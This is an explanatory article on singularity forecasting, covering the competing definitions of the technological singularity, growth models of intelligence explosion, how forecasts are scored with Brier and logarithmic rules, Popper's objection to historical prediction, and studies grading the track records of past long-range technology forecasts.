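# Is singularity forecasting research or opinion? Methods, evidence and track records of long-range technology predictions

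## What a singularity forecast claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control, usually because artificial intelligence has begun to improve artificial intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for it in the 1960s. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave it its present name, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in 2005 and predicted it for 2045. Others have since predicted dates for it by fitting equations, polling researchers, extending computing trends, or simply naming a year in an interview.

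A forecast that the singularity will come in 2045, or next year, gives a date for an event, as a weather forecast does. But nobody can say whether the date was right if well-placed observers cannot agree whether the event has occurred, and in 2026 they disagreed. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the founders of the payments company Stripe had told investors that the world entered the singularity on January 1. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would go only as far as "the foothills". According to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell flatly denied it and added that Altman did not believe it either.

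### Four versions of the claim

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people, and Good expected such machines to design all the machines that came after them. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that if people designed the machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

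Good's argument assumes that intelligence is a quantity that can be compared across systems, and that machines do what they are capable of doing. It also does not specify how large each improvement will be. If each were half as large as the last, even an endless series would add up to only twice the first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), stated that an explosion requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Whether AI research meets that condition is an empirical question that Good's reasoning does not settle.

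Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, accepted Good's runaway but cared more about what people could know of it in advance. Humans run "what if" simulations in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than animals can adapt through natural selection. Vinge thought an entity that ran such simulations far faster still would open a similar gap between itself and us, and at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". (In a 1983 essay, quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Vinge compared this point to the center of a black hole.) Vinge considered networks, brain-computer interfaces and biology, as well as computers, as possible sources of superhuman intelligence. Without superhuman intelligence of some kind, there would be a glut of new technology but no singularity.

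Under this version, forecasters may date the arrival but can't describe what follows. Yudkowsky gives the strong form of the reasoning with the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. The analogy proves less than it seems to, because anyone could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat an amateur without foreseeing any of its moves.

Kurzweil's version concerns technology as a whole. Better tools help people build better tools, so change accelerates, and he holds that it follows curves smooth enough to extrapolate. He places the singularity in the period when machine intelligence exceeds humanity's collective intelligence and people merge with their machines. His version doesn't depend on a particular moment when an AI designs its successor.

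Then there is the mathematical sense. A quantity that doubles every two years is finite in every year one can name. But suppose the computers are designing the computers, so that each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, which sums to four years, and by then speed has passed every finite level. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the equation that modelers commonly use:

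dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant and r sets the strength of the feedback. At r = 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, A goes to infinity at a finite date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that a curve going to infinity crosses every threshold, so nobody has to agree on which threshold counts. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, though. Ord doubts that any researcher in the field does, and treats the date as a time before which something missing from the model must take over. Kurzweil thought this kind of singularity unlikely, arguing that a finite world has no room for infinite knowledge.

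Good's, Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas support one another in their modest forms, but Yudkowsky argued that their strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what Vinge considered unpredictable. They are also assuming a pace of progress that Good's self-improvement loop would have disrupted.

### What would count as seeing it

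*AI singularity explained* (Shivam) treats recursive self-improvement, Good's loop in which AI builds better AI, as a threshold that one can in principle check, since a system either does it or doesn't. In practice it comes in degrees, and Altman was already writing of a "larval version" in 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) sets a more demanding test, which is whether AI progress would accelerate even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. This test is clear but hard to apply, because AI companies keep adding chips and, as Tadepalli notes, the field has no agreed measure of how far AI research has been automated.

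The available numbers are suggestive at best. OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of AI agent activity per human workday in its research organization by mid-August 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this counts activity and does not estimate research labor, and that growing computing power confounds it. The paper also gives a formula for how soon an ideal observer, who sees every improvement arrive and knows the starting pace, could tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. If each improvement adds 10% and the feedback has the strength used for illustration in the paper, the answer is roughly 30 improvements at a 5% error level. No real observer has that much information. Ord is more pessimistic, arguing that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

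There is a good deal of evidence for Kurzweil's kind of acceleration. Kahn reports that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year and that company formations through its incorporation service more than doubled. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) cites AI systems solving longstanding mathematical problems, designing viruses and operating laboratory equipment. Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, uses "singularity" to mean a speed-up of science so great that people struggle to keep pace, and these examples are real evidence for that. Kahn's figures and Clark's examples are much weaker evidence for Good's loop, because AI could transform mathematics and small business while itself improving at a constant rate.

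AI could also greatly speed up progress without producing a singularity. Ord observes that if AI made AI research ten times faster and the multiple then held steady, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. The growth curve would keep its old shape, but few institutions could follow what was happening.

Vinge's horizon is the hardest to observe, because failed predictions are what confirm it, and the failures of ordinary bad forecasting look much the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares it to drifting across the edge of a black hole, where everything still seems normal to the person falling in. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) raises the related puzzle that if everything speeds up uniformly, people on the inside might not feel an explosion.

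Agreeing on a definition would help, but people can still disagree about whether it has been met. Two South African experts interviewed by TechCentral accepted the same test, AI that improves itself, but one said it had been passed and the other said it had not.

### Substitute milestones

Most serious forecasters therefore ask about other milestones, commonly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or an AI that can replace human AI researchers. Surveys use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor, meaning that machines could take over every occupation. For milestones like these, forecasters can at least try to write resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened.

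The choice of milestone can move the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor, although the two milestones sound the same to a casual reader.

Each substitute also drops part of the original claim. Chalmers breaks the argument into stages: AI reaches human level, then exceeds the most intelligent human, then exceeds that human by as much as the human exceeds a mouse. A forecast of AGI covers only the first. A reader who takes "AGI by 2030" to mean "singularity by 2030" is assuming the later stages without evidence. An automated AI researcher is closer to Good's idea, but its arrival would still leave open whether machine researchers can overcome the growing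 difficulty of the problems and the limits of their hardware.

Narrower measures leave out more. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers said what evidence would change their minds, and coding ability came up eight times. One participant suggested counting the doublings until AI could handle 40-hour tasks, at which point "you can put it on a calendar". This measure, the time horizon used by the research group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a set success rate. But Ord argues that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and that a system could have that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

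### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and conditional claims

A forecast is a claim about a defined future event that gives a date, a probability or both. In 2010, for example, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one-half. People will be able to check whether it arrived by then, provided they can agree on what "human level" means.

A projection is a calculation of what follows from a set of assumptions, without any claim that they hold. Li and colleagues put published estimates of the feedback, together with a doubling time of 4.5 months, into a growth equation whose solution reaches infinity after 16.65 months. Two other ways of converting the doubling time into a growth rate give 11.54 and 19 months. Li and colleagues state that such numbers are not forecasts of AI development. A headline announcing that scientists had calculated a singularity within 17 months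 would present the projection as a forecast by omitting its assumptions.

A scenario is a detailed description of how events could unfold. Its writer need not think it likely, and it can be useful even if it never comes true. Vinge, who expected the singularity, also described a world without one: hardware progress levels off because nobody can automate the design work, and machines become very powerful but never "wake up". Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts much as they would scenarios, like the contingencies that defense planners must prepare for even when the odds are low.

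Chalmers's central premise is that if there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be AI far more intelligent still. Someone can accept this and still believe that AI will never surpass human intelligence. Chalmers adds "soon after", meaning within decades, and "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of will or deliberate prevention. These qualifications are reasonable, but they mean that no date follows from the premise until someone estimates when AI will surpass humans and how likely the defeaters are.

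"The singularity will come in 2045" often combines several of these. It may contain a projection (computing trends continue) and a conditional (machines of that power would improve themselves), both stated with the confidence of a forecast.

### Reading a date

A single year also doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100, those dates are the forecast's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile. The median is not necessarily the most likely year, and the forecast has not failed if 2045 passes without AGI, because it put half of its probability after that date. The 10th percentile may matter more than the median to anyone making plans. A second forecaster with the same median but a 10th percentile of 2042 would give very different advice about the next five years.

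The average is a poor summary of when a forecaster expects a singularity. If the forecaster gives any probability to "never", the average waiting time is infinite, while the median stays finite as long as "never" gets less than half. Li and colleagues find that the average wait is also infinite in a model where the explosion is certain to come, because the feedback may be only barely strong enough to cause it.

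Forecasters distinguish two ways of arriving at such percentiles. The inside view works from the details of the case, such as how fast chips improve, how much research AI can do, and what obstacles remain. The outside view sets those details aside and asks how similar cases turned out. Vinge's essay contains both. He expects superhuman intelligence largely because computer hardware has been improving steadily, which is inside-view reasoning. He also repeats the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, which is outside-view reasoning.

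Neither an inside view nor an outside view is safe alone, because an inside view can leave out the obstacle that turns out to matter, and an outside view depends on which cases the forecaster considers similar. For example, a near date for the singularity looks like one more in a long series when compared with earlier predictions about AI, but an acceleration looks less strange when compared with the very long run of economic history, in which growth rates have risen substantially.

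Judging a forecast date therefore means asking whether its author reached it by a method that other people can check, and whether methods of that kind work this far ahead for an event with no close precedent. The answers can differ, since a date can be wrong despite a careful model, or right even if it was a guess.

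## How a prediction is scored

People can learn whether a forecasting method works only by comparing its past predictions with what happened. Weather forecasters can do this every evening, but nobody can do it for a prediction about AI until the predictor has said what outcome would make it wrong.

### From a loose claim to a scoreable one

The claim "AI will transform everything soon" is too vague to be proved wrong by any particular year. If ordinary life looks much the same in ten years, the predictor can say that "transform" referred to science and that "soon" meant soon by historical standards. If offices have changed but hospitals haven't, the predictor can say that "everything" wasn't meant literally.

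To make the claim scoreable, the predictor must first pick an observable event, such as a halving of the number of software developers working in the US. The predictor must then set resolution criteria. These could use the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment figure for the occupation, and should cover what happens if the Bureau redefines the occupation or stops counting it. Finally, the predictor must add a deadline, such as the figure for May 2035, and a probability. The claim is now that there is a 15% chance that the Bureau's figure for May 2035 will be less than half its figure for May 2026.

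Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a large forecasting platform, call for question writers to provide all of this except the probability, which the forecasters supply. They also include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a clairvoyant who sees the future perfectly could tell you if the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" has difficulty passing, because the clairvoyant would first have to ask what counts as a goal. "Will the singularity come by 2045?" has the same problem, as does the term "AGI", which *Best practices for question writing* gives as an example of ambiguity.

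A question can look precise and still fail the test. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Here "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those could come months apart. In 2016 two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a mainly cultured-meat item for under $100. According to Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, they needed an arbiter because it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant.

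A clearly worded prediction is still hard to score if the data don't exist. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecasting system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, to gauge whether a project to end respiratory infections would succeed. The system put the chance at 7%, partly because the US doesn't routinely count colds across the population, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate.

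A precise question can also miss the broader change it is meant to measure. The number of software developers could halve in a deep recession that had little to do with AI, or hold steady while AI transformed medicine. Metaculus advises asking several narrow questions about a broad theme. For "Will the US decline as a world power?" it suggests asking about GDP rankings, the dollar's reserve status and public debt. Together these questions cover more of the theme, but someone still has to judge whether the answers amount to decline.

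### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Once events have resolved, a scoring rule turns the stated probabilities into a number. The most common one is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as the scores here.

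The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, here called q:

Log score = −(1/N) Σ ln q

Lower is again better under this sign convention.

Suppose Ada and Ben both forecast whether some AI milestone will arrive by 2030. Ada says 2% and Ben says 20%.

| | Ada (2%) | Ben (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.9604 | 0.6400 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0004 | 0.0400 |
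| Log score if it happens | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| Log score if it doesn't | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Ben scores much better than Ada if the milestone arrives, although he also thought it unlikely, and Ada scores slightly better if it doesn't. Even if Ben is right and the true chance is 20%, Ada will get the better score four times out of five. A skeptic can therefore outscore a better forecaster on most questions about unlikely, important events, and the better forecaster's advantage shows only over many questions. If Ada and Ben gave the same two answers every time, Ben would have the better Brier score overall if such events happened more than 11% of the time, and the better log score if they happened more than about 8% of the time.

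The log score penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. If someone says 0% and the event happens, the log penalty is infinite, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. The difference between two forecasters' log scores also measures how strongly the outcome favors one forecast over the other. Ben gave the event ten times the probability that Ada did, so if it happens, the outcome favors his forecast by ten to one. If it doesn't happen, the outcome favors Ada's by only 0.98 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to one.

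Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. If Ben believes the chance is b and states p, his expected score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The second term doesn't depend on what he says, and the first is smallest when p = b. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between p and the outcome, Ben would do better to lie. With a belief of 20%, he would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 20% and only 0.20 for saying 0%. Brier worried about weather forecasters "playing the system" in this way. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea of rewarding honest forecasts back at least to 1952 and I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion.

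The guarantee holds only for forecasters who care about their average score. Someone who wants to be remembered as the person who predicted the singularity may do better by exaggerating, since people forget most failed predictions.

A forecast that spreads its probability over many dates can be scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits to work from 1976. For each date, the score in effect takes the squared error of the predicted probability that the event will have happened by then, and it adds up these errors. Nobody can complete the sum for an AGI forecast until AGI arrives, but the errors for years that have already passed can count against the forecaster now.

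### Calibration, discrimination and skill

A single average score can't distinguish between different kinds of failure. Brier also reported 85 forecasts of rain, grouped by the stated probability. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters gave a probability below 20%, but only half the time when they gave 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter periods from drier ones, an ability called discrimination. But their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur, was poor at the top of the scale, and they could have improved their scores just by being less confident.

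A forecaster can also have perfect calibration but no discrimination, for example by saying 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. Gneiting and Raftery therefore say forecasts should be as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on few outcomes, while staying calibrated.

Skill is improvement over a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could have used. For the Brier score the usual formula is

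Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative number. In Brier's worked example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. It rained three times, and forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, so the skill score was about 0.55 (1 − 0.19/0.42).

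The choice of baseline matters a great deal for rare events. If something happens once in fifty years, a person who says 0% every year gets a Brier score of 0.02, which looks far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50% but requires no insight. Someone who correctly predicted "no human-level AI next year" for decades would have a record of this kind. For quantities that improve steadily, such as chip speed, the baseline should be a forecast that the trend continues.

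People can disagree about how much skill the same result shows. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for movie takings. The sports gain sounds small, but it was half as large as the statistical model's gain from using the teams' win-loss records.

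Comparing raw scores from different sets of questions is even riskier, because one set may have been easier, as Gneiting and Raftery warn. A Brier score of 0.1 on next month's elections is almost no evidence that the forecaster would beat someone who scored 0.2 on AI milestones.

*The knowability of the future*, a preprint, reports the largest test of calibration so far, covering about one million resolved questions on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Its main result, as quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, is that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, although there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. The preprint suggests that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed", but good calibration alone can't establish that, because a forecaster who only recites base rates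 is also well calibrated. Results for forecasts over hours to years are also weak evidence about forecasts over decades.

### How long a record has to be

If a futurist makes ten yes-or-no predictions and gets seven right, the 95% confidence interval for their true hit rate runs from about 35% to 93%. Someone with a true hit rate at the bottom of that range would still get seven or more right 2.5% of the time, and someone at the top would get seven or fewer right equally often. Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least seven right about 17% of the time.

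With 70 right out of 100, the interval shrinks to roughly 60% to 79%. You'd need around 180 questions to have an 80% chance of telling a 70% hit rate from a 60% one at the usual significance level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters led AI systems by 0.26 points per question, but the p-value was 0.935, so the lead could easily be noise.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but a futurist's predictions often aren't. If all ten depend on computers getting cheaper, they are closer to one prediction than to ten. The calculations also assume that we chose the futurist before seeing the results. If a thousand people answered ten yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, we should expect about one of them to get every answer right, and we would be more likely to hear about that person than about the others.

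Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that organizers with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%. They note that this doesn't work when questions take many years to resolve. No forecaster has a record of a hundred independent, resolved thirty-year forecasts about AI.

### When a date passes

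A missed date should count against a forecast to a degree that depends on the probability the forecaster gave, which we can calculate with Bayes' rule. People often treat a miss as a refutation regardless of that probability.

Say you are undecided between a forecaster who gave the event a probability p of happening by a certain date and a rival who said it had no chance of happening by then. You start at 50% for each. The date passes and nothing has happened. The forecaster's view gave this outcome a probability of 1 − p, and the rival's gave it 1, so your credence in the forecaster's view should now be

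(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + 1)

Your credence falls from 50% to 47% if p was 10%, and from 50% to 5% if p was 95%. These figures assume a rival who gave the event no chance. Your credence would fall less against a rival who gave it some chance.

Small misses add up. If a forecaster says every January that there is a 10% chance of AGI that year, and ten years pass without it, the probability of that outcome under their forecasts was 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A reader who started with equal credence in the forecaster's view and in the view that AGI had no chance of arriving in those ten years should now have about 26% credence in the forecaster's view.

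A forecaster may also move the date honestly. The forecaster in the earlier example gave AGI a 50% chance by 2045 and 90% by 2100. If 2046 arrives without AGI, that forecaster should say 80% by 2100 even if they have learned nothing else, because the 50 points assigned to dates up to 2045 have been ruled out and 40 of the remaining 50 fall before 2100. An observer can distinguish this from postponing a failed prediction only if the forecaster published the probabilities beforehand. If the forecaster gave only a year, the scoring formula has no value for p, and arguments about whether the prediction failed can go on indefinitely, as they have over Ray Kurzweil's predictions.

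### An event with no precedent

Calibration compares the probability a forecaster gave to a group of different events with the share of those events that happened. A forecaster's 20% predictions about an election, a drug trial and the singularity can all go into one group, and if the forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events in that group should happen. A 20% chance of the singularity therefore has a meaning even though the singularity can happen only once.

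This makes the forecast meaningful but not necessarily trustworthy. Most of the group will be elections and drug trials, and a forecaster who is good at those may be very bad at predicting singularities. Scoring predictions of nearer milestones based on the same reasoning is more informative, although it can't test the stages after human-level AI.

Base rates are also hard to establish. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has failed to happen in n periods a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next, but it doesn't specify when to start counting. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2026, counting years from 1956, when AI research got its name, gives a 22% chance that it will arrive within the next twenty years. Starting in 2012, when deep learning took off, raises the chance to 57%.

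A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters expect to receive the score and care about it. They have little reason to do either when a question resolves in 2100, or after an event that might eliminate the institution keeping score.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that the trouble went deeper than short records. His target was historicism, his name for theories, Marxism above all, that claim to find laws of history and to foretell its next stage from them. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, he argued as follows:

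1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Therefore historicism is mistaken in its basic aim.

The first premise is hard to deny, and it applies to the singularity more than to almost anything else, since a singularity would largely be a growth in knowledge. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Popper supported it by saying that we can't anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow, because if we could, we'd know it already. He accepted that this was not a proof, but said he had one, which he published in 1982, that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results.

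Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short version of Popper's argument is true only by definition. A professor could equally tell students that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, which is true but doesn't show that any such questions exist. The objection seems logically right, but Popper still has a good empirical point. Mises Wire concedes that the past is full of discoveries nobody foresaw.

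Forecasters can predict a capability, or a rate of improvement, without knowing the discoveries behind it. People at the start of the twentieth century predicted television, though they could not build one. Predicting the exact design of a better chip amounts to inventing it, but a forecaster can predict that computing will get cheaper without knowing the design. A forecaster can also give a 60% chance that machines will pass a certain test by 2030 with no idea how they will do it.

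Popper wrote that his argument is compatible with testing theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions, and that it rules out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. The commentator Samuel Brittan went further, saying that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology", a remark Routledge prints on its page for the book.

But Popper also answered forecasts based on rates by distinguishing laws from trends, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Society is neither isolated nor repetitive, and a trend within it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Anyone who extends a computing trend to 2045 is therefore also predicting that funding, physical limits and the supply of new ideas will allow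 it to continue. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that treat trends as laws. It doesn't rule out a forecast that names those conditions and gives a probability below 100%, although it is a reason to keep that probability modest when the horizon is long.

It applies to skeptics too, because someone who is certain that human-level AI needs a breakthrough that is a century away is also predicting the growth of knowledge.

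## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

Several researchers have graded old technology forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The share they judged correct ranges from under 10% to more than 75%. Part of that gap reflects real differences between fields of technology, but much of it comes from which forecasts the researchers chose and what they counted as correct.

### *The Year 2000*

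In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurology. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half had arrived by then.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% passed. Cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers were among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation lasting months or years was among the worst.

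Muehlhauser, who was studying old forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser therefore infers that they gave each of the original hundred a chance of more than 83%. Giving all hundred a 90% chance would have produced a Brier score of about 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

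Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, takes a kinder view of the same result in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but thinks they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. The two readings are compatible, because forecasters can be poorly calibrated and still know something about the future. But whether 45% is impressive depends on how likely these innovations looked in 1967, and nobody polled other experts about them at the time.

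### Forecasts by the hundred

A single book's forecasts may be unusually good or bad, so analysts at a US consultancy, later called Bryce Space and Technology, collected forecasts from many documents. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported on the first project, which covered about 300 technology forecasts, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still succeed.

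*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that analysts found a success rate of 38–39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. The 14% excludes forecasts of more than 20 years, which the analysts had removed as outliers. In a much larger follow-up in 2012, the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Short-term forecasts again did better than longer ones.

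Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew them from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from spaceflight to population. The analysts could verify 435 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to assess. Of those 435, 152 (35%) succeeded under the same 30% rule. For technology alone, 47 of 128 (37%) succeeded. The documents included *The Year 2000*, and 12 of its 32 verified forecasts (38%) succeeded, somewhat below the 45% success rate that Albright's panel had found for the book's list of innovations.

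The success rate barely changed with the forecast horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the 30% rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so the similar rates don't mean that thirty years ahead is as easy to predict as ten.

Forecasts of 11 to 20 years succeeded 33% of the time here, while those of 11 years or more succeeded only 14% of the time in the first project, even though the same firm applied the same rule both times. This difference is harder to explain, but the choice of documents probably accounts for much of it. Open Philanthropy had picked its documents partly for analytical rigor, and many of the forecasts in them were about slow-moving quantities such as population.

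Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method beat a random guess, which the analysis estimated would succeed 21% of the time. The statistical test could not show this, because it checked only whether each method was significantly *worse* than a guess, and Mullins treated any method that was not as better. Forecasts drawn from experts passed even though they succeeded only 17% of the time. The results for trend analysis, models and scenarios are high enough above 21% to support the claim for those methods, if one accepts that baseline. The 21% figure assumes that predicted dates are spread evenly over 36 years and actual events evenly over 59, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it unconvincing as a baseline.

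Both Bryce studies found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. At least in the 2018 study, however, this finding covers only events that eventually happened. If a forecaster predicted a machine for 1985 and nobody has built it yet, the forecast counts as a failure but isn't included in the average timing error. Forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic than the finding suggests.

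### The military forecasts

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much better result. They took 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with four to ten scientists grading each one. The average grade was 0.76.

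Kott and Perconti's standard was much easier to meet than the 30% rule. A technology counted if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had qualified a working system through tests, offered one for sale or fielded one experimentally. It did not have to be common or useful, and there was no limit on how early it could appear. Under the 30% rule, a weapon predicted in 1996 for 2020 would have had to appear between about 2013 and 2027, but Kott and Perconti would have counted it even if it had appeared in 1998.

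The graders judged the forecasts in 2018, two years before the date in question, so a few verdicts may have depended on their own expectations. They also left out vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "it is possible, if sufficient progress is made" became "will be available". Removing caveats makes a forecast easier to fail, which tends to lower the score, yet the score was still high. Without the caveats, we also can't tell from the study whether the forecasters had the right level of confidence.

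Other measures give different headline numbers for the same 81 statements. Kott and Perconti report that 81% were at least half true, and that 89% pointed to research directions that were still active and had made significant advances. The second measure may be useful for allocating a research budget, but under it a forecast of fusion power by 2000 would count as a success as long as people kept making progress on fusion.

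Kott and Perconti summarize two other studies with similar horizons, one by Albright and one by Parente and Anderson-Parente. The second checked 18 predictions made in 1981 about mental health care and found 13 of them (72%) correct thirty years later. Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

### Choosing whom to grade

Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection was that people are bad at predicting the distant future, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade past predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Selective examples can make long-range forecasting look good or bad, and Karnofsky tried to avoid this by choosing the three before knowing how well they had done. Arb graded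 only predictions from their nonfiction.

Its researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and hired contractors to help score the predictions. The figures below are for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. A "difficult" prediction is one the scorers thought went beyond the trends of the time or was oddly detailed.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous | Difficult predictions correct |
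|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the surface. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would have invented time travel. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, judged that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren’t great, but weren’t terrible either". Karnofsky's assessment, "fine", is only slightly more favorable.

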